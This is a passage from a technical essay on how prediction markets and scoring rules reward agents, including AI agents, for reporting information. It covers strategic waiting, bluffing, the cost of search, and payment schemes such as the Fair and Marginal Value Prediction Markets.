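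When both signals mislead, the first agent owes 1.32 bits and the second owes 1.77, and each must put down that amount as a deposit. An agent that reports 100% and is wrong owes an infinite amount, which, as Hossain and colleagues note, no platform could collect. A working scheme must therefore cap how extreme a forecast can be.

When the signals disagree, the second agent moves the forecast back to 50%. One agent then gains exactly what the other loses, so the principal pays nothing overall. On average, an agent earns more for contradicting the current forecast than for confirming it. Once the first agent has moved the forecast to 80%, the second expects to earn 0.32 bits if its signal is negative and 0.12 bits if it is positive.

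A late agent might also copy earlier information and present it as new. Suppose that both signals are positive and the third agent, which has no signal, pushes the forecast from 94.1% to 98.5%, as if it had a third positive signal. It gains 0.07 bits if the answer is "yes" and loses 1.93 if the answer is "no". On average it loses 0.05 bits, but it gains 16 times out of 17, so a principal that judged agents on only a few questions could easily mistake it for a contributor.

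### The same rule as a market that sells shares

Most prediction markets ask people to trade shares, and Hanson's rule can work this way too. The principal runs an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. A Yes share pays 1 if the answer is "yes", and a No share pays 1 if it is "no". After agents have bought y Yes shares and n No shares, Chen and Pennock's cost function, written here in base 2 with the scale set to 1, is

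C(y, n) = log₂(2^y + 2^n).

A buyer pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The current price of a Yes share is 2^y/(2^y + 2^n), which is also the market's forecast.

In Case A, the first agent buys two Yes shares for log₂ 5 − log₂ 2 = 1.32, which moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80. If the answer is "yes", it receives 2 and makes 0.68. Otherwise it loses the 1.32. The second agent also buys two shares, but they now cost log₂ 17 − log₂ 5 = 1.77, so it makes only 0.23 if the answer is "yes". These payments match those in the table because y − C(y, n) is the logarithm of the Yes price, so a buyer's profit if the answer is "yes" equals the change in that logarithm.

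Each winning share pays a fixed amount, so later purchases cannot dilute its payout as they can in a dynamic parimutuel market. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that buyers also need no separate deposit, because the purchase price already covers the most they can lose. They also cite a laboratory comparison by Jian and Sami, in which the share-trading and forecast-reporting versions performed about equally well.

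### Payments in Case B

In Case B, where the answer is "yes" if two private coin flips differ, the first agent leaves the forecast at 50% and earns nothing. If it also announces its flip, the second agent can move the forecast from 50% to certainty and earn the full log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the first agent keeps quiet, the second can't improve the forecast either, and the principal learns nothing. The first agent earns zero either way, so it has no incentive under this rule to announce its flip.

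The principal can sometimes fix this by asking more questions. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a presidential candidate whose election depends on the Iowa caucus. A local voter knows whether the candidate will win Iowa but not how that will affect the election. An analyst in Washington knows which Iowa result would lead to the presidency and which to defeat, but not whether the candidate will win Iowa. Each believes the candidate has a 50% chance of becoming president, and a market on that question alone stays at 50%.

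If the principal also opens a market on Iowa, the voter can move that forecast from 50% to nearly 100% and earn almost one bit. The analyst sees this and earns almost another bit in the election market. The voter now earns as much as the analyst, but the most the principal may have to pay has doubled to 2 bits.

This works only if the voter goes first. An analyst who arrives earlier knows only how the two questions are connected, not the answer to either one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a single market over every combination of answers, where an agent can bet on one event conditional on another. The analyst could then bet that the candidate will become president *if* they win Iowa, and would be rewarded for knowing the connection. With four combinations, the maximum total payment is log₂ 4, which is still 2 bits.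 Hanson also proves that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule guarantees that such a bet leaves the forecast for Iowa unchanged.

It is hard to know which extra questions to ask, and the principal must also be able to observe their answers. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan show that a principal that doesn't know how the agents' information fits together may need a prohibitively large number of securities, even if it cares about only one event. Hanson's combined market doesn't require the principal to choose among the combinations, but their number doubles with every yes-or-no question, so updating the prices can require too much computation.

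Hossain and colleagues instead pay for evidence directly, by lowering the scale b as useful evidence accumulates. An agent that submits evidence without moving the forecast receives the fall in b multiplied by −log of the probability that the current forecast gives to the eventual answer. This payment is never negative. Suppose that in Case B the first agent's flip lowers b from 1 to 0.8. At a forecast of 50%, the first agent receives 0.2 bits whatever the answer, and the second agent receives the remaining 0.8. The total still cannot exceed 1 bit. But somebody has to judge how much the flip should lower b, here by 0.2, before anyone knows what the flip will lead to.

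### Credit depends on the forecast an agent finds

The rule credits an agent for moving the forecast towards the truth when it reports, which can differ from having good evidence. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran markets of this kind with language models as traders. In one set-up, the answer was "yes" only if three independent coin-flip signals were all positive, and each of three agents saw one signal. The correct starting forecast was therefore 12.5%, but some markets opened at 50%.

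All three signals were positive. Honest agents would have moved the forecast from 50% to 25%, back to 50% and then to 100%. By Hanson's formula, the first agent would lose 1 bit and the other two would gain 1 bit each, even though all three held equally good evidence. The first agent would lose because its correction, though sensible given what it knew, would have moved the forecast away from the eventual answer. It still has reason to be honest, because it expects to gain 0.19 bits when it reports. If the market had opened at 12.5%, each agent would have gained 1 bit.

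An agent can also lose all its credit to a faster rival. Suppose two agents each pay for the same search and find the same document, which is right 80% of the time. The first to report expects to earn 0.28 bits. The forecast then already matches the second agent's belief, so that agent earns nothing, like one that never searched. Schoenebeck and colleagues observe that prediction markets tend to pay only the first agent to bring each piece of information, which is why bettors pay courtsiders. The second agent would still earn nothing if it had started searching much earlier but reported one second after the first.

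## When do agents report at once, and when do they wait or mislead?

An agent that reports only once under a market scoring rule does best by telling the truth, but agents on a shared task can usually report more than once.

In the smallest game where waiting or bluffing can raise an agent's score, Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Both know this order and the probability of each combination of signals and answer. The market starts at the prior and scores reports with the logarithmic rule, in bits.

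Bob has only one turn, so he reports honestly, and Alice does the same on her last turn. As long as each can infer the other's signal from the forecasts, the final forecast contains both signals. Because the payments telescope, together they receive a fixed average amount, equal to the value of both signals combined. Alice's first report affects only how they divide that amount, so she does best by choosing the report that leaves Bob the least.

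### Signals that are independent given the answer

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues prove that Alice's first report should be honest if the signals are independent given the answer, as in Case A. They start with a simpler game in which Alice and Bob each report once and Alice chooses who goes first.

Say the forecast stands at r, Alice's signal is a, Bob's is b, and the answer turns out to be z. If Alice goes first, she earns

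log [Pr(z | a) / r(z)].

If she goes second, she replaces the forecast that Bob made by combining r with his own signal. She then earns

log [Pr(z | a, b) / Pr(z | r, b)].

Given the answer, Alice's signal says nothing more about Bob's, so Bayes' rule gives

Pr(z | a, b) = Pr(z | a) Pr(b | z) / Pr(b | a),

Pr(z | r, b) = r(z) Pr(b | z) / Pr(b | r).

Here Pr(b | r) is the probability that someone who believed the forecast r would give to Bob's signal. When we divide one line by the other, Pr(b | z) cancels. Going first therefore beats going second by log [Pr(b | a) / Pr(b | r)], whatever the answer. Alice doesn't know b when she chooses, so she averages over it:

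Σ Pr(b | a) log [Pr(b | a) / Pr(b | r)], summed over Bob's possible signals.

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), which is never negative and is zero only if Alice's signal and the forecast r give the same predictions about Bob's signal. So Alice wants to go first.

Now suppose Alice has her extra turn again and opens with a report r that isn't her honest belief. Bob combines r with his signal and Alice corrects the result, so from r onwards she is going second. If she had opened honestly, she would have earned the same as for moving to r and then straight to her true belief, so from r onwards she would have been going first. Opening honestly therefore earns her more than opening with r, and the difference is exactly the divergence above.

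In Case A, if Alice's signal is positive, she expects Bob's to be positive with probability 68%. If she waits and leaves the forecast at 50%, the forecast implies a 50% probability that Bob's signal is positive. The divergence between these probabilities is 0.096 bits, so waiting cuts her expected payment from 0.278 to 0.182 bits. If she reports 20%, as if her signal were negative, the divergence is 0.39 bits, and she expects to lose 0.11 bits overall even after correcting the forecast at the end.

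Chen and colleagues also show that no other equilibrium exists, provided that every possible signal changes its holder's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief. Bob's expected payment works out as

H(b | Alice's report) − H(b | z),

where H is entropy. In words, it is the uncertainty about Bob's signal that remains after Alice's report, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the answer were out. Alice can influence only the first term. Her report can't say more about Bob's signal than her own signal does, so an honest report leaves Bob the least.

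The result extends to any finite number of agents and turns. We can treat all the agents that report between any two of Alice's turns as a single Bob with a richer signal, and then work backwards from the end.

### Signals that are independent of each other

Some signals, such as votes in an election, help produce the answer instead of reflecting it. These signals can be independent of each other but become dependent once the answer is known.

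In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues use a market on whether two coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. If the coins are fair, the market opens at 25%. An honest Alice moves it to 50% if she sees heads and to 0% if she sees tails.

Suppose Alice has tails and Bob trusts her. She reports 50%, as if she had heads. If Bob has heads, he moves the forecast to 100%. Alice knows that the answer is "no", so she moves it to 0% and collects an infinite payment. Even if the principal limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%, she expects 2.73 bits from bluffing and 0.40 from reporting honestly.

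Bob shouldn't fully trust Alice's report. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a restricted game in which Alice must either report honestly or act as though she had heads. With fair coins, she reports honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise acts as though she had heads, whatever she saw. If Bob has heads and sees a report of 50%, he raises it only to 75%. When Bob doubts her this much, Alice earns the same by bluffing as by reporting honestly.

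However, Alice does even better if she can pass. The table gives average payments in bits when Bob knows which plan she is following.

| Alice's plan for her first turn | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Report honestly two-thirds of the time, otherwise act as if she has heads | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| Leave the forecast at 25% | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Gao, Zhang and Chen prove a test for such tables in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*. An opening plan cannot be part of an equilibrium if another plan would give Alice a higher payoff, assuming that Bob understands whichever plan she uses. Here the test rules out both honesty and the mixture. The bluffing equilibrium exists only because the restricted game doesn't let Alice pass.

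Alice also expects to earn at least as much by moving after Bob whenever their signals are independent of each other and the market opens at the prior. Her belief after seeing only her own signal is an average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing both. Averaging brings her belief and the forecast closer together, and the logarithmic rule pays her less, in expectation, when they are closer.

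Gao and colleagues describe every equilibrium for such signals when the number of turns is finite, assuming that every signal always affects the forecast and that agents can read one another's signals from honest reports. If the agents are ordered by their last turns, each one reveals nothing until the agent before it has had its last turn. Chen and colleagues prove that when there is no final turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of reports, because an agent about to reveal the last missing information would rather mislead the others and report again later.

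Gao and colleagues report that a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami confirmed the predicted behaviour for both kinds of signal when participants knew the trading order in advance.

The incentive to go second is strongest in Case B, because the second agent earns the full bit. But with fair coins, a 50% forecast by itself doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so Alice might wait and still learn nothing from Bob's report.

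Coins that land heads 60% of the time avoid this complication. The market opens at 48%, and one flip moves it to 40% or 60%, which reveals the flip. The first agent to report expects 0.028 bits, and the second expects 0.971. In the three-turn game, Alice passes, Bob reports for his 0.028 bits because he has no later turn, and Alice collects the rest. If Bob had a turn after Alice's last one, he would be the one to pass.

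### Substitutes and complements, defined exactly

Chen and Waggoner turn these examples into a general theory. Let V(S) be the expected score of an honest forecaster that has seen the signals in S. Let A and B be any two groups of the agents' signals, and let A′ be a less informative version of A that still contains any signals A and B have in common. The signals are substitutes if

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

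for every such choice. In other words, B adds at least as much to a little information as it does to a lot. For complements, the inequality points the other way.

There are three versions of the definition, which differ in how A′ may fall short of A:

- **Weak:** A′ leaves out whole signals.
- **Moderate:** A′ may also be any fixed summary of A, such as whether a number is high or low.
- **Strong:** A′ may also contain random noise, as when an agent tells the truth only some of the time.

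Substitutes or complements are strict if the inequality is strict whenever A′ is strictly less informative than A and neither A nor B contains the other.

The strong version matters because agents can reveal part of what they know. Suppose the answer has two bits. Alice and Bob both know the first, and the second is the Case B puzzle, for which each holds one coin flip. If each agent reports everything at once, Alice earns 1 bit for the shared fact and Bob earns 1 bit for completing the puzzle. If Alice passes first, they swap roles and still earn 1 bit each. But Alice can earn more by reporting only the shared fact at first, because if Bob then discloses his flip, she completes the puzzle and earns both bits.

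Chen and Waggoner prove two main results about equilibria:

- **All agents rush.** If the signals are strict, strong substitutes, then in every equilibrium each agent reports everything it knows before the next new agent has its first turn. This holds for any group of agents and any order of turns.
- **All agents delay.** If the signals are strict, strong complements, then every perfect Bayesian equilibrium follows the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which each agent waits for the one before it to finish.

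If signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of turns for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone rushing. Likewise, if signals are not strong complements, there is some order for which no such equilibrium has everyone delaying.

The proof for substitutes is simpler because an agent can secure its payment on its own by reporting everything now and never returning. An agent that delays relies on others to report later. For example, Bob might threaten to keep quiet if Alice passes, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out that threat because he would lose money by carrying it out.

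Both results also require signals to be *distinguishable*, meaning that no two different combinations of signals lead to the same forecast. Case A fails this condition because one positive and one negative signal give a forecast of 50% whichever agent holds which. The earlier proof by Chen and colleagues doesn't need the condition, so its conclusion for Case A still holds.

The same reasoning applies outside prediction markets, as in a question-and-answer forum that Chen and Waggoner discuss, where each participant may post once, whenever it chooses. The asker secretly draws a threshold and rewards the participant whose post raises the answers' total value past that threshold. A participant's chance of winning is proportional to the value its post adds, so participants post early if their information is substitutable and late if it is complementary.

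### Signals in between

Many signals are dependent both before and after the answer is known, but this doesn't always lead to delay. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the market is again on whether two coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin, and Bob has a 50% chance of seeing the same coin and otherwise sees nothing. Alice should report at once, because Bob has no information that she lacks and may take credit for hers if she waits.

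Gao and colleagues study the three-turn game for signals in between when Alice's signal has two possible values. In any equilibrium, she opens in one of three ways. She reports honestly, she reveals nothing, or she always reports r when she has one of the signals and chooses at random between r and the truth when she has the other. They don't prove that an equilibrium always exists.

They do give an example in which honesty is an equilibrium, but its signals are only slightly dependent given the answer. When the answer is "yes", for instance, one pair of signals occurs 33.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% if the signals were independent. So honest reporting can still be an equilibrium after a small departure from the conditions of Case A, but the example doesn't show how large the departure can be.

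*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate Alice's best opening. It uses a version of the game that Kong and Schoenebeck introduced in 2018, in which Alice publicly commits in advance to how she will turn her signal into a message. She then cannot bluff, but she can still be vague. Her best policy is the one that leaves Bob the smallest expected payment.

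This makes her problem one of Bayesian persuasion, the study of how a sender can influence a receiver by choosing in advance what to disclose. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that Alice's best policy is also approximately an equilibrium of the ordinary three-turn market, where she makes no promise, meaning that neither agent can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

Their algorithms can also test whether two signals are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. The exact test applies to scoring rules whose expected score is piecewise linear, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of values that Bob's signal can take. The logarithmic rule isn't piecewise linear, but the algorithms can approximate Alice's best policy under it if her signal has only a few possible values. These results cover two agents and three turns, so a principal with ten agents that write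 free text could not apply the test directly.

### The same signals under another scoring rule

Chen and Waggoner prove that under the logarithmic rule, signals that are independent given the answer are always strong substitutes. This is not true of every proper scoring rule. Schoenebeck and colleagues give a counterexample with the quadratic rule, which pays 2p − Σq², where p is the forecast probability of the correct answer and Σq² is the sum of the squared forecast probabilities of all the answers. In their example, the prior probability of "yes" is 2%, and each agent has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time.

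The table compares the average value of each report under the two rules. The rules use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Report | Forecast if all signals so far are positive | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5% | 0.0017 | 0.0234 |
| Second | 24.6% | 0.0041 | 0.0221 |
| Third | 56.6% | 0.0062 | 0.0194 |
| Fourth | 83.9% | 0.0051 | 0.0157 |

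Under the quadratic rule, the third report earns almost four times as much as the first. An agent that expects to be first therefore has a reason to wait, even though the signals are independent given the answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the first report earns the most and each later one earns less.

The difference comes from how the rules treat small probabilities. One positive signal moves the forecast from 2% to 7.5%, and the quadratic rule gives little credit for this because the absolute change is small. A later signal can move the forecast much further, across the middle of the range. The logarithmic rule responds to proportional changes, so it already gives substantial credit for nearly quadrupling a small probability.

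The incentive to wait also depends on the prior. If the prior is 50% and the signals are the same, the first report is worth 0.18 under the quadratic rule and the second 0.085, so the reason to wait disappears. A principal should be more careful with the quadratic rule when asking about rare events, such as a serious flaw in a piece of software, than when asking about evenly balanced questions.

### What can the principal do?

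Allowing only one report per agent removes bluffing under a market scoring rule, but it also prevents agents from adding evidence they find later or correcting a mistake. Agents may still delay if they can choose when to report. In Chen and colleagues' model, when Alice can choose the order and her signal and Bob's are independent of each other, she makes Bob go first.

If agents report in a fixed order and each reports only once, an agent's best choice is to report honestly on its turn. A fixed order alone isn't enough, since the three-turn game has one and Alice can still wait or bluff. The drawbacks are that an agent that finds something early must wait until its turn to report it, and a slow agent delays everyone behind it.

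An agent's reward also depends heavily on its position. With the 60% coins, the agent placed first expects 0.028 bits and the one placed second expects 0.971, so an agent that knows it will go first has little reason to look for its coin. The principal could draw the order at random after the agents have gathered their evidence, so that each expects 0.50 bits before the draw. This would even out the expected rewards but would not bring the information in sooner.

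Chen and colleagues propose discounting later payments by multiplying gains and losses by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, after each round in which Alice and Bob have both reported. Honesty remains the only equilibrium when signals are independent given the answer. When signals are independent of each other, discounting weakens the incentive to wait. In the two-coin game, passing would earn Alice 0.5δ and honesty would earn her 0.311, so she prefers honesty to passing if δ is below about 0.62.

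Bluffing is harder to deter. If forecasts can reach 0% and 100% and Bob trusts Alice, her bluff still has an infinite expected payment at any discount. If forecasts are capped at 1% and 99%, δ has to be below about 0.30 for honesty to have a higher expected payment than bluffing.

Chen and colleagues therefore don't promise honesty for such signals. They prove that in any equilibrium the forecast approaches the one that uses both signals, even if the agents sometimes bluff. Let D be the value of both signals together, and let C be the sum of what each agent would earn by going first, divided by D. After k rounds, the average information still missing from the forecast is at most

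D(1 − C) / (1 − δᵏ).

In the two-coin game, C is 0.77. With δ = 0.5, at most 0.38 of the original 0.81 bits are still missing after one round. With the 60% coins of Case B, C is 0.056, and the formula guarantees no progress until the fifth round. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the signals that give agents the most reason to delay.

Discounting also penalises agents that have done nothing wrong. With δ = 0.5, an agent that finds new evidence in the third round receives a quarter of what the same improvement would have earned in the first. A principal may accept this if the information loses value over time, but otherwise it discourages agents from continuing to search.

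The principal can also change the scoring rule. In the 2% example, switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic rule makes early reports worth more, but the principal must then cap extreme forecasts. More generally, Chen and Waggoner suggest a rule that pays well for small movements away from the prior and relatively less for movements further out. To design such a rule, the principal has to know roughly where the agents' signals will move the forecast. The payments may also no longer match what the information is worth to the principal.

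No scoring rule can make the agents in Case B report at once. Chen and Waggoner prove that the two flips are complements under every scoring rule, for coins whose probability of heads is from 25% to 75%. The principal would have to pay for the flips themselves, for example through an extra market like the one on the Iowa caucus.

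## How should payment reflect the cost of finding information?

The theory of waiting and bluffing assumes that agents already have their signals. When agents have to pay for their signals, the payment rule also affects how much they spend on searching. They spend too little when they free-ride and too much when they race to be first.

Human traders search for information in both useful and wasteful ways. Michigan Public's *TV antennas and Super Bowl rehearsals* (2026) describes prediction-market traders who buy TV antennas to hear live events a fraction of a second before their rivals. Another trader flew from Ohio to California to time a rehearsal of the Super Bowl's national anthem from outside the stadium, and found that nobody else had come. His trip gave the market information it didn't have, whereas the antennas, like courtsiders, only give traders a brief head start. A rule that pays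 whoever moves the price first rewards both kinds of searching.

### Two agents in a race

Schoenebeck and colleagues model search with an access function F, where an agent that spends effort c gets its signal with probability F(c). Suppose there are two agents and F(c) = 1.5c, so an agent that spends 2/3 is certain to get its signal. A signal reveals the answer exactly, and knowing the answer is worth 1 to the principal. The first agent to report the answer receives 1, and if both find it, each is equally likely to be first.

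Suppose each agent searches hard enough to succeed with probability f, which costs it 2f/3. Total welfare is the chance that at least one succeeds, minus both agents' costs:

1 − (1 − f)² − 4f/3 = 2f/3 − f².

This is highest at f = 1/3, where it equals 1/9.

The agents have a reason to put in more effort than this. An agent that succeeds expects to receive 1 − f/2, because its rival also succeeds with probability f and, when both succeed, takes the prize half the time. Each extra unit of success probability costs 2/3, so both agents increase their effort until 1 − f/2 = 2/3, which gives f = 2/3. They then find the answer with probability 8/9 and spend 8/9 between them, so total welfare is zero. An agent's success helps the principal only if the other agent fails, which happens a third of the time, but a successful agent collects the prize two-thirds of the time.

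Schoenebeck and colleagues state that welfare is zero for every linear function F(c) = λc with λ above 1 and two or more agents. Their proof relies on an equilibrium in which agents are indifferent about how hard to search, and this equilibrium exists only if there are at least λ agents. With two agents and λ = 3, each puts in effort of 1/3 and is certain to succeed. Welfare is then 1/3 rather than zero, though still below 4/9, the highest welfare possible when both agents put in the same effort.

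The waste is also severe when extra effort has diminishing returns. If F(c) = 1 − e^(−3c), the highest possible welfare is 0.30, however many agents share the work. Ten racing agents achieve about 0.11, and welfare approaches zero as more agents join.

All these optima are for agents that make equal effort. In the first example, a single agent that searches until it is certain to succeed produces welfare of 1/3, while two that search equally produce at most 1/9. Even under the racing rule, the other agent would then stay out, because half a prize doesn't cover a cost of 2/3. A principal that can tell its agents who should search may therefore avoid much of the waste without changing the payments.

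### Paying each agent as if it had reported last

If the principal can't assign the search, it can change what a success earns. Schoenebeck and colleagues' *Fair Prediction Market* is for a single batch of reports with a common deadline. It pays agent k

S(p, y) − S(p₋ₖ, y),

where S is the principal's scoring rule, y is the outcome, p is the forecast that uses every report and p₋ₖ is the forecast that leaves out agent k's. This is the agent's *marginal contribution*, the value of everyone's information minus its value with one agent's report left out.

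To calculate p₋ₖ, the principal needs each agent's evidence separately, so each agent reports how much more likely its signal is under one answer than under the other. A positive signal in Case A has a ratio of 4 to 1, and an agent without a signal reports 1 to 1. The principal multiplies the prior odds by all the ratios to get p, and by all except agent k's to get p₋ₖ.

In the race, an agent now receives 1 only if it succeeds and its rival fails. Its expected payment if it succeeds is 1 − f, so both agents stop at 1 − f = 2/3, or f = 1/3, which is the best common effort.

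Let V be the value of the final forecast, V₋ₖ its value without agent k's report, and cₖ the agent's cost. Agent k's utility is V − V₋ₖ − cₖ, while total welfare is V minus all the agents' costs. The two differ only by V₋ₖ and the other agents' costs, which agent k's effort doesn't affect. Any change in effort that raises the agent's expected utility therefore raises expected welfare by the same amount. The principal doesn't need to know F or the accuracy of the signals, but S must reflect what the forecast is worth to the principal.

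Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that this scheme has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which agents report truthfully, make the best common effort, and do not expect to lose by taking part. They assume that signals are equally accurate and independent given the answer, and that each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The theorem covers only plans in which all agents behave alike, so the principal could not use it to find the better plan of using a single searcher.

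Case A shows how the Fair Prediction Market discourages a search that isn't worth its cost. Suppose a signal costs 0.20 bits to find and two agents that search are equally likely to report first. Under a market scoring rule, the first report earns 0.278 bits on average and the second earns 0.182, so each agent expects 0.23 bits and both search. But the second signal adds only 0.182 bits, less than it costs. The Fair Prediction Market pays each agent an average of 0.182 bits if both search, so one of them is better off not searching.

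The principal no longer has the fixed limit on total payment that a market scoring rule provides. If three agents have signals like those in Case A, two positive and one negative, and the answer is "yes", the principal pays 1.12 bits, while a market scoring rule would never cost more than 1. On average, the principal pays less than the signals' combined value when they are substitutes and more when they are complements. If the principal could combine the two coin flips in Case B, each agent would earn a full bit, so the principal would pay 2 bits for 1 bit of information. Shapley payments, by contrast, add up to exactly the combined value.

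### Paying for as long as a finding is useful

A batch payment gives no credit for reporting before the deadline. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore designed a second scheme, the *Marginal Value Prediction Market*, for information that loses value over time. Each agent chooses its effort, waits a random time for its signal and then decides when to report. More effort makes a short wait more likely. The principal maintains the actual forecast p(t) and, for each agent i, a second forecast p₋ᵢ(t) that ignores that agent's report. Once the outcome is known, agent i receives

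∫ [S(p(t), y) − S(p₋ᵢ(t), y)] h(t) dt,

where h(t) is how much the principal values a good forecast at time t.

Suppose that in Case A the first agent reports at the start and the second reports when half of the total time value has passed. The first agent expects to earn 0.278 × ½ + 0.182 × ½ = 0.23 bits, and the second expects to earn 0.182 × ½ = 0.09 bits. An agent that reports a conclusive fact one second before its rival earns only what one second of better forecasting is worth, so it has little reason to buy a faster connection.

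An agent that delays its report loses the payment for the time it waited and gains nothing. This holds even for the rare event under the quadratic rule, where the third report is worth the most. An agent that reports first still benefits when later reports make its evidence more valuable, because the principal keeps comparing the two forecasts.

The theorem for this scheme also assumes that each agent reports only once, that h is always positive with a finite total, and that extra effort has diminishing returns on the chance of having a signal by any given time. Under these assumptions, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which agents report truthfully and immediately and make the best common effort.

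This theorem doesn't cover Case B, but the same payment would reduce the incentive to wait there too. If the principal knew how to combine the flips, both agents would earn a full bit, weighted by the time left once both had reported, so neither would gain by making the other go first.

These payments resemble those of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard design that bases each participant's payment on how its presence affects everyone else. VCG requires the principal to calculate every participant's utility, which it can't do here because it never learns their effort. VCG also makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do, whereas in the Marginal Value Prediction Market honesty is best if the others are honest, and an agent's best level of effort depends on how much effort the others make. When the market calculates an agent's payment, it removes only the agent's report,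 not the agent itself, and treats everything the other agents did as fixed.

Schoenebeck and colleagues compare their scheme with an ordinary prediction market in simulations with two agents. In one set, the first report is worth 2, the second adds 1, and the value of a forecast decays exponentially. Solving their equations for four search speeds gives these equilibrium efforts:

| Search speed (λ) | Ordinary market | Marginal Value Prediction Market |
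|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The ordinary market pays according to the order of reports, and faster search speeds up both agents equally, so their effort is the same at every search speed. The right-hand column shows the best common effort. Compared with this, agents in the ordinary market put in too much effort when search is very fast or so slow that most of the value has gone by the time they finish, and too little at a speed of 3.

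In another simulation, where signals reveal the answer exactly, welfare in the ordinary market approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The new scheme keeps total welfare and the principal's share high when there are many agents and search is fast. These results are calculations of what perfectly rational agents would do, not experiments with people or language models.

A small change in the cost of information can have a large effect on an ordinary market's accuracy. In an example from *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), no trader buys information when its marginal cost is above 4.5, and the market is no more accurate than a poll. When the cost falls just below 4.5, one trader buys information in some situations, and the market's accuracy jumps to 1. The poll's accuracy improves only gradually as the cost falls.

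### What a copied report does to these payments

Schoenebeck and colleagues treat every report as separate evidence in both of their schemes. They do not test what happens when one agent copies another, but their formulas make this easy to calculate for Case A.

Suppose one agent finds a positive signal and reports 4 to 1, and an agent without a signal repeats that report. The principal multiplies the ratios and moves the forecast to 94.1%, although the evidence supports only 80%. Leaving out either report gives 80%, so in the Fair Prediction Market the finder and the copier receive the same payment. Each gains 0.23 bits if the answer is "yes" and loses 1.77 if it is "no". On average, each receives

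0.8 × 0.23 − 0.2 × 1.77 = −0.17 bits.

If the copier had kept quiet, the finder would have expected to gain 0.28.

A copier that cares about its payment will therefore keep quiet. But that doesn't protect the finder from an agent that copies out of habit, as language models often do. Two honest agents would suffer the same loss if they each paid for a search, found the same document and reported it as separate evidence.

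The principal might notice that the two reports contain the same evidence and count it only once. The forecast would then be correct, but removing either report would leave it at 80%, so neither agent would be paid. To pay the finder, the principal would have to know that the second report would not have existed without the first.

The timed scheme is kinder to the finder because it also pays for the period before the copy appeared. If a fraction w of the total time value has passed by then, the finder expects

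0.28w − 0.17(1 − w)

bits, and the copier expects −0.17(1 − w). The finder breaks even at w = 37%, before counting its search cost. If the value of a good forecast halves every day, the copy would have to come at least 16 hours after the original. Software can copy within seconds, which would leave the finder almost as badly off as in the batch version. If the principal counted duplicates once, the finder would expect 0.28w and would no longer lose money on average, but a fast copy would still take away nearly all its reward.

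### Which scoring rule gives the strongest reason to search?

Marginal-contribution payments use the principal's own scoring rule, so agents weigh costs as the principal would. A principal with a limited budget may instead want the rule that makes searching worthwhile for an agent at the highest possible search cost. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for this rule in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, for a single agent and payments between 0 and 1.

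For a yes-or-no question, the answer is a V-shaped rule. The agent's expected payment is lowest if its belief equals the prior and rises in a straight line on either side. In effect, the agent bets on one of the answers at odds that would be fair at the prior. If the prior is 50%, it receives 1 for choosing the right answer and 0 otherwise. A signal like those in Case A raises its chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so it will pay up to 0.30 for that signal. Other rules with the same payment limits do much worse:

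| Scoring rule | Highest cost the agent will pay |
|---|---|
| V-shaped | 0.30 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, with forecasts capped at 1% and 99% | 0.04 |

The V-shaped rule pays the same for a 60% belief as for a 95% one, so the agent has no reason to distinguish between them. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule solves this while barely weakening the incentive.

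They also find that averaging scores over many questions can greatly weaken the incentive to search. Suppose an agent investigates ten independent yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, and has a 10% chance of learning the answer to each. If the principal averages ten V-shaped scores, searching raises the agent's expected score by 0.05. If the agent can instead choose, after searching, which one question the principal scores, searching raises its expected score by 0.33, because the agent has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer.

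The best rule is different if the principal doesn't know how accurate the agent's information might be. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive in the worst case. They find that the quadratic rule is optimal for a broad class of forecasts based on large samples, and that the logarithmic rule is optimal when an agent keeps refining its estimate of an unknown probability from yes-or-no observations.

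Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, drop the assumption that agents care only about their average payment. In their example, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer to report 50%. If the principal knows how risk-averse the agent is, it can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Liu and Saona prove that for yes-or-no questions, the strongest incentive to search still comes from a rule that pays only according to which side of the prior the report falls on.

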